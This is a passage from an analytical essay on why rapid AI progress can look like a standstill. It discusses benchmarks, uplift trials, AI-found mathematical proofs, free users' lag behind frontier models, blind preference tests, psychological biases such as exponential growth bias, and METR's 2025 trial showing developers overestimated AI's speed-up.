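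This is hard to explain if only test-taking has improved. It also confirms that benchmarks overstate models' ability, because a model that scores near the maximum on many of them still falls short of the professional on most freelance projects. However, the projects have a written brief and a finished product, and a judge can miss a flaw in the product that would cause the client trouble a year later.

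A smaller experiment measured how much a better model helps its users. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. All had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. If Fable 5's higher scores had come only from practice on benchmarks, it should have helped much less. But this was a pilot with a single task, and a script's running time is very easy to check.

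When an AI solves an open problem in mathematics, it is almost certainly not repeating a leaked answer. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to have come from brute force. In November AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

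These three problems are too well known for an old paper to have solved them without anyone noticing, as can happen with obscure problems. Mathematicians can also check the results themselves, so the models could not have succeeded by exploiting a grader.

A list of a model's successes leaves out how often it fails. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is remarkable in mathematics, where one proof of a famous conjecture justifies many failed attempts, but it would be useless in accounting, where nearly every answer has to be right.

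Failed proofs do little harm because someone can recognise and discard them. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (2026). No similar check exists for a hiring decision or the choice of a research direction, where a bad answer can look good for years. A model could have become much better at such work since 2022, or hardly better at all, and we couldn't tell which from these results.

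## Why can a better model feel the same to the person using it?

A person can use AI every day while it improves quickly and, without any faulty reasoning, believe that it has hardly changed. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (January 2025) that progress had moved to work that most people never do. In mid-2023 the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest graduate-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 was outscoring experts in the field. Few people ask a chatbot such questions, but users still ran into invented facts and chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry".

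Lovely had changed his mind since June 2024, when he predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, as he recalls in a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* His explanation is good but incomplete. Many people also use weaker models than those in the charts, or can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

### The ceiling on everyday tasks

In the item response formula behind capability indices, a one-unit rise in a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on every task by about 2.7. Even a gain that large can matter little to someone whose tasks are easy.

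| Task | Success before | Success after | Trials needed with each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | about 570 |
| Middling | 50% | 73% | about 65 |
| Hard | 5% | 12% | about 230 |

The last column gives the number of tasks a careful user would have to try with each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Someone who sets five easy tasks a day would need nearly four months with each model, and few users keep any record of their results.

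A person's usual requests act as a private benchmark, which can saturate like any other. After three such gains, the model would succeed on 95% of the middling tasks, and the person who sets them could reasonably think from then on that AI had stalled. Over the same period, its success rate on the hard tasks would have risen from 5% to 50%.

Most people's requests are probably relatively easy. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports a poll in which 58% of recent AI users had used AI to look up information in the past week. Only 18% had used it for technical tasks, which many of the best-known benchmarks test.

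A model can make mistakes when looking things up, and the person using it may not see them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 62% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on questions about finance, medicine and law. Failures on the easy task in the table fell by about the same proportion. A user who never checks the answers would not have noticed the old errors, and so would not notice that there are now fewer of them.

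### The model people actually get

Charts of AI progress usually follow the best model available, but most people don't use that model. Days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Sam Altman said that the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (quoted in Willison, 2025).

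Before GPT-5, about 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, though they were paying for access to one. On Epoch AI's index, the reasoning model o3 scored about 18 points above the last version of GPT-4o in its data, which is more than a year's progress at the recent pace. One enthusiast quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* wrote that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were "stuck on GPT-4o".

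GPT-5 was supposed to fix this by automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model. Altman's figures show that it helped, but they cover only the first few days, and most free users still didn't use a reasoning model. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan than Plus. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost. The Decoder adds that reasoning models can take several minutes to answer and most users don't want to wait.

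By late spring 2026, ChatGPT's free default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. It scored 143.6 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than two weeks earlier, scored 158.7. The best models had passed 143.6 by March 2025, so a free user was more than a year behind the frontier.

Then in August OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the free default. Luna scored 156.2, only 5 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users. By this score, free users gained almost a year's progress in a week. Their real gain may have been smaller, because Epoch may have let Luna reason for longer than it does in an ordinary free chat. The Decoder complained that free users still had no access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI replied that free users' capabilities had only grown. Both statements are true. A user's experience is a poor guide to progress at the frontier because it can stay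 the same for months while the best models improve, then change suddenly when a company switches the default.

The ceiling on everyday tasks and the lag in access affect many of the same people, because those with the weakest models also tend to give them the least demanding work. Among employed Americans who use AI, Epoch AI found that 38% of those on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among people who paid for their own subscription and 76% among those whose employer paid. Epoch can't tell whether better access leads to more use at work or the other way round.

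Some people never try the leading model. When Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March, 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude. Three months later, a Claude model took first place on Epoch's index.

Laboratories also withhold their strongest models from the public for a time. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and a group of partners used it for this before the public could. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing strongly suggests that AI found them, but doesn't prove it. Yet Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports no detectable increase between its June and September polls in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident.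 A security engineer could have seen a major change over the summer while everyone else noticed, at most, a few more software updates.

### Many small steps

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for about a year. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* likewise explains that progress had felt slow because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller.

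The size of GPT-5's improvement looks very different depending on which earlier model it is compared with. The time horizons used for the last column come from METR's original task suite, and Epoch AI calculated the larger of the two increases.

| Comparison | Time between releases | Gain on Epoch's index | Growth in 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | under 4 months | 2.9 points | 1.5 times |
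| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 23.8 points | 25 times |

The pace is almost the same in both rows, with the index rising about 0.8 points a month and the time horizon doubling about every six months. People who called GPT-5 a small step and people who called it a huge one were mostly describing progress over different lengths of time. Those who called it a small step have a point, though, because the average since GPT-4 includes the nearly flat year when GPT-4 was the top model, and GPT-5 should arguably have beaten that average.

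Some critics made a third comparison, between the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and the earlier step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. New Scientist judged the newer step smaller on many benchmarks. When Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, asked which ones, the reporter pointed to MMLU and to HumanEval, a programming test on which GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that no model could gain another 67 points from a starting score of 67%.

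Time horizons have no such ceiling, and by this measure progress did not slow after GPT-4. The horizon doubled every 6.6 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By Epoch AI's figures, it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lovely concedes that GPT-5's smaller multiple suggests a relative slowdown, but GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, while GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3.

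The names and timing of OpenAI's releases made GPT-5 look like an even smaller step. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names, including o1 and o3. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that critics left those gains out when they compared GPT-4 with GPT-5. Someone who had used o3 every day would have found little new in GPT-5 in August 2025, while a free user coming from GPT-4o could see more than a year's progress at once if their question was routed to the reasoning version. Wildeford's *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* sums up this difference in its title.

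### Answers that are hard to judge

Blind tests remove the effect of names and hype, because people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Surge AI ran a blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 490 paid evaluators and 850 conversations. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of verdicts and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties. If GPT-5 was much better, they should have preferred its answers.

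Surge calls this a clear preference for GPT-4o, but the standard error of that 5-point difference is more than 3 points, so there may have been no preference. The test also used the chat version of GPT-5 and covered only personal topics, such as life advice and venting. It is good evidence that GPT-5 was not noticeably better at these conversations, but it did not test mathematics or programming.

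In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, GPT-5's reasoning version ranked lower the more effort it used, although more effort generally improves benchmark results. The rankings come from votes by people in the middle of ordinary conversations with AI. Low effort ranked 14th, medium 19th and high 21st, while GPT-5's version for ordinary chat tied for first. The order stayed the same when Scale adjusted for style. Even when Scale paid people to write prompts specifically to compare the models, the reasoning version lost most of its contests against 11 of 12 opponents.

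These votes record which answer people liked, not necessarily which was correct. The extra reasoning may have made the answers worse for conversation, or improved them in ways voters couldn't see. Blind votes have also produced conflicting results. Interconnects reported that GPT-5 ranked first in every Chatbot Arena category at launch.

That website, now called Arena, has since separated out the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost tied on general prompts in December 2025, with ratings of 1465 and 1460. On the expert prompts, they scored 1440 and 1545. By the usual rating formula, voters would choose Opus's answer about half the time on general prompts and about 65% of the time on expert ones. But the expert prompts are harder and their voters also know more, so we can't tell from Arena's figures which of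 the two makes the difference visible.

A small medical study comes closer to isolating the effect of voters' knowledge. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of question patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, rating ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. Fifteen raters are too few for a precise estimate, but these laypeople would probably not have noticed if a chatbot's medical advice had improved or worsened by as much as the physicians' ratings differed.

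Experts also have this problem outside their own specialty. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) took questions on which experts and an AI judge disagreed most about the quality of long research reports, then let the experts reconsider. They deferred to the AI more often on topics that were only close to their field than on topics they knew deeply. Deferring was sensible, since the AI's explanation might be right, but it made their final verdicts less independent of the AI where an independent check would have been most useful.

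### Brilliant at one thing, hopeless at another

People who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones, so a silly mistake makes us doubt a person's deeper ability. AI models often solve hard problems and fail at easy ones. A model's miscounting the r's in "strawberry" was almost no evidence about whether it could repair a program.

A model can improve at most steps of a job and still fail at the whole job about as often, because it remains weak at one step. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps but only 30% of the time at the tenth. If the steps are independent, it completes the job 27% of the time. A new model that makes a tenth as many errors on the nine good steps completes it 30% of the time. Raising the success rate on the weak step from 30% to 60% would double the completion rate. A benchmark made up of only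 the nine good steps could therefore show a large improvement that the user would hardly notice.

Some weaknesses disappear quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Other weaknesses have lasted. In a benchmark it launched in the summer of 2026, Epoch found little evidence that models learn from experience when they play the same complicated board game over and over. People run into a similar problem when they have to explain the same preference to a chatbot every week.

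Business judgment is another weakness, and here the graders had the expertise to notice it. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six frontier models on 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe, using more than 4,000 hours of expert work. Under a generous definition of "solved", the best models solved barely 50% of the questions, while human experts solved more than 90%. The experts still saw large differences between models. Claude Fable 5 met 62% of the points on their checklists, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, met 43%. An executive who tried Fable 5 could correctly judge it much worse than a good colleague, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that it was no better than other models.

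### Invisible progress in 2026

Lovely's argument has held up fairly well, since the best models kept improving while free users were more than a year behind much of the time. His claim of a widening gap between how capable AI looks to the public and how capable it is has held up less well, at least for released models. On Epoch's index, ChatGPT's free default model was about 19 points behind the best public model in June 2026 and about 6 points behind in August. The gap between public and unreleased models is harder to measure.

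Progress also became obvious to some of the people it affected, including programmers such as Karpathy. Famous mathematical proofs gave the public evidence of progress that didn't depend on their own experience with a chatbot. A reader can understand that a problem from 1946 has been solved without following the proof.

Lovely also cited a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers as a sign that AI was already speeding up science. The study reported that AI greatly increased materials scientists' discoveries, but MIT later disowned the paper and TIME removed the reference. Without it, the case for hidden progress in January 2025 depended more on benchmarks than Lovely thought.

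Lovely also feared that policymakers would ignore what they couldn't see. Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete notes that the president soon allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China. The timing fits Lovely's fear but doesn't show that GPT-5's muted reception caused the decision.

The best reply to Lovely is that users who feel no improvement may be right that the new model is no more useful to them. If a model can already find a recipe and correct a letter, a successor that can prove theorems is no more useful for those tasks, and it may be less useful if it takes longer to answer. Epoch AI asks how much frontier progress matters to typical users, and its answer depends on why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. If the scores share a deep common cause,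 better programming should come with better answers to everyday questions. If they rise together only because developers work on everything at once, effort spent on programming could come at the expense of ordinary use. The votes against GPT-5's longer reasoning are slight evidence of such a trade-off.

The reply is strongest for a fixed set of tasks whose results the user can judge. It is weaker for medical questions, where making fewer errors helps patients even if they don't notice. It also leaves out tasks that people stopped giving to AI after an early failure. Someone who gave up on using a model to analyse spreadsheets in 2023 won't have noticed any improvement, because they haven't tried again.

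## Which habits of thought make fast growth look like a standstill?

Someone with a weak model, easy tasks or no way to check the answers can misjudge AI without reasoning badly. Psychologists have also found errors of reasoning that could mislead even someone with the best model and a chart of its results. Exponential growth bias, moving standards and adaptation would all make progress look slower than it is. Comparison with promises, memorable failures and motivated reasoning can distort a judgement in either direction. Nearly all the experiments are about something other than the pace of AI, so their findings apply to it mostly by analogy.

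### Straight lines through doubling series

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies at a steady rate. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on it in 1975. They showed people a rising series of numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the one before, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

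Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the size of the error with a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series multiplies by e*ᵇ* at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by *α*e*ᵝᵇ*. For most people, *β* was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph, while *α* was 1 or a little more. With *α* at 1, the typical guess for 1980 would be about 400 from the numbers and about 180 from the graph. Even a straight line through the last two numbers gives a closer estimate, at 613.

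Suppose the best AI model can complete one-hour tasks today, the best model four months ago could complete half-hour tasks, and task length keeps doubling every four months. Someone who extends the trend as a straight line would expect task length to grow by half an hour every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling series | Straight-line guess | Guess as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
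| 4 | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 75% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 50% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 2.5 hours | 31% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 4 hours | 6% |

Correcting the line as new results arrive doesn't fix this. If the forecaster redraws it every four months through the two latest points, each new forecast for a year ahead is still only 31% of the true value, a level AI will reach in a little over five months. A person can admit to having been too low, update honestly, and be too low by the same factor next time. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) suggests that longer experience may not help much either.

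The bias also appears where people have money at stake. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys that asked Americans how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase paid off in twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may think the rate is 20%, but it is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the loan each month and so doesn't owe the full $1,000 all year. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers controlled for many other differences between them.

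Expertise reduces the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, but not enough to be relied on. In a study of compound economic growth that Econlib (2009) describes, about 90% of participants underestimated the correct total of 239%, though experts were off by less. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found the bias even in educated people who knew about it. In an experiment that paid participants for accuracy, Langer found that they greatly overrated their intuitive estimates, and that a calculator could fix only part of the problem.

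### What the pandemic experiments add

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a March 2020 study in which Americans guessed the number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. People can therefore misperceive growth that has already happened as well as growth to come, even when the figures are widely followed. In a study by Ryan and Evers (2021), 77% of predictions of future case numbers were too low.

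Lammers and his colleagues then tried two remedies. In one experiment, people who read three sentences explaining that cases kept doubling every three days estimated the past curve more accurately. In another, everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, but half had to estimate in three-day steps instead of going straight to day 15. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other half. Earlier attempts at correction had mostly failed, and the researchers suspect that theirs worked because the virus mattered so much to participants.

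The most dependable remedy for underestimating exponential growth is a logarithmic chart, which turns a steady doubling into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential curves. The error shrank when the vertical axis was logarithmic and when the data had less noise. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people forecast epidemics from charts, and their guesses were close to the target on a logarithmic axis and far too low on an ordinary one.

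The evidence on training is more mixed. Ciccione and his colleagues found less bias in people who knew more mathematics. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with more mathematical education started out no better than others but gained more from instruction. Timmers and Wagenaar had more success using falling series instead of rising ones. When 35 students at Utrecht continued the falling series, the typical *β* rose from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.65, and the best quarter got the answers right. A chart of the falling price of a fixed level of AI ability might therefore mislead people less than a chart of rising task length, though this is a guess.

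Low guesses may be more justified than the experimenters allowed. Real growth runs into limits, and Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve, which levels off, may fit the long run better than an exponential one. The spread of the virus, for example, slowed. The United States had about 200,000 recorded cases at the end of March 2020 and about a million a month later, so cases had gone from doubling every three days to doubling roughly every thirteen. Anyone who extrapolated from the March rate would have overestimated the April total by a factor of about 200. But expected limits can't explain all of the bias. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students to assume that nothing would stop the trend, and Lammers's participants misjudged growth over days that had already passed.

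### How much the bias explains about AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function", and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also applies the human preference for straight lines to AI. Neither paper tests the idea. The 2026 paper also illustrates the opposite danger, overstating growth. It extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects AI about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, but the doubling time describes task length, not general capability. The paper acknowledges that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

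Exponential growth bias matters only for quantities that grow exponentially. Time horizons do, but Epoch AI's capability index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, so a straight line is a good way to extrapolate it.

People who extend a doubling series as a straight line still expect progress, and then get more than they expected. They should therefore say that AI keeps surprising them rather than that it has stalled. This bias could well explain forecasts that were too low, including some that Benjamin Todd has acknowledged, but it is a poor explanation for claims of a plateau.

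Lammers's first experiment comes closer to explaining them, because participants remembered the early numbers as higher than they were. If users remember GPT-4 as better than it was, they will see less improvement since, but they would have to misremember it very badly to see none. Several of the best-known doubters also weren't extending a curve by eye. Dettmers, for example, based his case for a stall on exponentially growing costs, so if he is wrong, this bias isn't the reason.

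A related error could make an acceleration seem less important than it is. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between two-thirds and three-quarters of participants thought that slowing an epidemic would prevent fewer cases than the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth. The same people might underrate how much it matters whether time horizons double every seven months or every four, even if they accepted that the pace had changed.

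### Moving standards and familiarity

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the "AI effect" as the tendency to assume that a task needs intelligence while machines fail at it, then to decide that it didn't once they succeed. Alan Turing seems to have anticipated this. He thought we are little tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict, and he wanted the judges in his test not to be experts on machines. If he was right, specialists should be more prone to the AI effect than the public, because they know how the machines work.

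Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* collects the usual examples of people raising the standard for intelligence as AI improves. Chess was treated as a measure of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it mattered less. The Turing test was the main standard for decades, but GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025 with little press coverage. If ability and the standard rise at the same speed, the distance between them never changes, and an observer can say "still not intelligent" every year while the models improve enormously. Moving standards could therefore lead people directly to claim that progress has plateaued, unlike exponential growth bias.

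Yet raising the standard is sometimes right. *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out that researchers often stop counting a task as AI when a program solves it without anything like general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that chess does not require a broadly capable mind, as some people had believed. This defence is weaker for current models, since one model can write software, translate and prove theorems. It still applies in part, because such a model may fail at things we expected any system that met the old standard to do.

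A critic who set a standard in advance is in a stronger position. In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, then built the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure it. gus1365199 suggests in *Summits and Goalposts* that the later versions keep this definition and so don't move the goalposts. The new versions can still mislead a casual reader, because scores start again near zero on each one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't cancel what earlier models achieved on the first version. Marcus has complained about unreliability since 2022, and his standard on that point has hardly changed either.

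Experiments give the AI effect less support than the anecdotes do. The psychologists Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people before ChatGPT made language models famous. Participants who read an article about advances in AI rated traits such as humour, personality and beliefs as more essential to being human than did those who read about something else or nothing at all. But the classic AI effect requires people to devalue abilities that machines have, and those who read about AI did not rate logic, memory and language, which they thought AI shared, as any less essential. The researchers also did not ask participants how fast AI was improving.

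Adaptation is a different process with a similar result. A person may still believe that translation takes intelligence but stop being impressed when a machine does it. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) connects this with a joke by Douglas Adams that new technology seems like the end of civilisation until it has been around for about ten years and turns out to be all right. The paper offers no experiment, and of the explanations that predict underestimation, adaptation has the weakest support, though it is plausible. If each new ability excites people for a few weeks and then feels normal, they will notice a large jump and miss the same gain spread over six releases. Using a two-year-old model for an afternoon would be an easy way to find out how much one has adapted.

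### Errors that can go either way

When people judge an AI model against what somebody promised, their conclusion depends on the promise as well as the model. If a company hints that its next model will handle eight-hour tasks and it handles only four-hour ones, people are disappointed, even though the model can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor could. Had the company promised three hours, the same model would have exceeded expectations. Judging this way makes progress look slow during periods of hype and fast when expectations are low. Greenblatt avoided this error in his response to GPT-5.

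The psychologist Ed O'Brien studied a related habit in fourteen experiments with 10,556 people, who judged wrongdoers of various kinds that were improving (summarised in Kevin Lewis, *Pro and Con*, 2022). Participants tended to dismiss those that fell short of complete reform as "all the same", even though some had improved more than others. People might similarly dismiss a chatbot that makes 60% fewer factual errors because "it still hallucinates". However, O'Brien's participants were partly reacting to what falling short seemed to reveal about the wrongdoer, and people may not draw that kind of conclusion about software.

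Memorable failures distort judgment through availability, the psychologists' term for judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed the effect with arithmetic. People who estimated 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 came closer to the answer, 40,320, than people who estimated 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, because the first few products they worked out were larger. With AI, the examples that come to mind are often funny mistakes. Suppose chatbots answer 100 million questions a day and give an embarrassing answer once in 10,000, or 10,000 times a day. If use grows tenfold while the failure rate falls by four-fifths, there will be 20,000 embarrassing answers a day, and a person who judges by screenshots of them will think AI has got worse.

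AI's successes can be just as memorable as its failures. A reader who remembers that AI disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, but never hears about the thousands of problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress, will overestimate how fast AI is improving. There seems to be no experiment on whether vivid failures or vivid successes affect beliefs about AI progress more.

Motivated reasoning means examining unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. An illustrator who is losing commissions to AI has a reason to dwell on its mistakes, and so does a linguist whose theory implies that language models can't work. Founders and investors have a reason to overlook those mistakes. The direction of the bias isn't always obvious from a person's position, since a company may want investors to think it is progressing fast and regulators to think there is no hurry to regulate.

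Lammers's first experiment provides some evidence that loyalties can affect how people see growth. Conservatives underestimated the spread of the virus more than liberals did, at a time when President Trump was playing it down. Their guesses were higher than the liberals' for the first three days, so they saw a flatter curve overall rather than simply giving lower numbers. The researchers attribute this to misleading information from Trump, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from wishful thinking.

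For AI, the closest evidence is a survey of experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Those who wanted to build more powerful and general systems as fast as possible held different technical beliefs from those who never wanted AGI, and short readings hardly changed anyone's mind. People may be fitting their technical beliefs to what they want, but the results would look the same if they based what they want on their technical beliefs. That would be quite rational, since someone who thinks AI will be easy to control has good reason to want it sooner. A professional forecaster also warns in Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* that the more we know, and the more confident we are in that knowledge, the more easily we dismiss information that doesn't fit.

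### What naming a bias can prove

No published experiment since 2025 appears to have compared people's estimates of how fast AI has improved against a measured series. Neither the expert survey nor the AAAI's survey of researchers was about pace. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tested beliefs about AI in a laboratory, but it focused on people's tendency to expect AI to make the choices they would make themselves. Researchers could easily run an experiment on pace by showing people the time horizons up to 2024, on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis, and asking them to guess the next two years.

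Even a clear result would not show whether a particular sceptic was wrong. A biased person can hold a true belief, and the list of biases is long enough to fit almost any opinion. Someone who says progress has stalled may have exponential growth bias, while someone who says it is speeding up may be swayed by vivid successes or by owning Nvidia shares. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on how people misjudge global risks, advises critics to address an opponent's factual errors before explaining them psychologically, because if there are no errors, the psychology hardly matters.

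Finding a bias is a reason to rely less on a person's impression, but not a reason to believe the opposite. If Marcus would have called GPT-5 underwhelming whatever it could do, his verdict is weak evidence about GPT-5 either way. The same goes for Altman's "There is no wall". Dettmers's forecast depends on the future price and performance of chips, so his motives for making it don't affect whether it comes true.

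## How well do people judge what AI does for their own work?

In the experiments on exponential growth, people answered questions about number series and a virus, which most of them had little direct experience with. Programmers who use AI all day see it succeed and fail on familiar work, so we might expect them to know roughly how much it helps. In early 2025, METR tested this by comparing how programmers believed AI affected their speed with the times they recorded.

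### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers. Each regularly contributed to an open-source project, one whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

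Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks lasting about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

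Choosing the tasks before the coin flip avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which often counted lines of code or submitted changes to measure output. AI can raise both numbers without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one change into several.

METR compared the times by fitting

ln *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* ln *F*.

Here *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The change in time due to AI is e*ᵝ* − 1. The formula includes the forecast to adjust for differences in task difficulty. By chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder, so a plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%.

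| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought afterwards that it had taken 80. The outside experts' forecasts were further off, although METR had described the study to them in detail and offered them money for accuracy.

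The interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero, and it was somewhat wider when METR accounted for the chance that it could have recruited different developers. AI may therefore have made little difference to the developers' speed. But the 20% time saving they believed in is far outside the interval, so the trial is much better evidence that they overestimated how much AI helped them than that AI slowed them down.

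The participants predicted fairly well how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They also had some ability to rank tasks by how well AI suited them. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, a third or more. But on most tasks, they overestimated how much AI would help.

### Why the developers didn't notice

METR looked at 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code had to stay to support older data. The fifth reason was the developers' optimism, which may have led them to use AI where it slowed them down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. One developer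 spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

The misjudgment is understandable. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. People can reasonably prefer two hours of easy work to an hour and three-quarters of hard work, but they may also remember the easy work as shorter. METR's interviews gave mixed support for the idea that lower effort explains the misjudgment, since other developers noticed no difference in effort.

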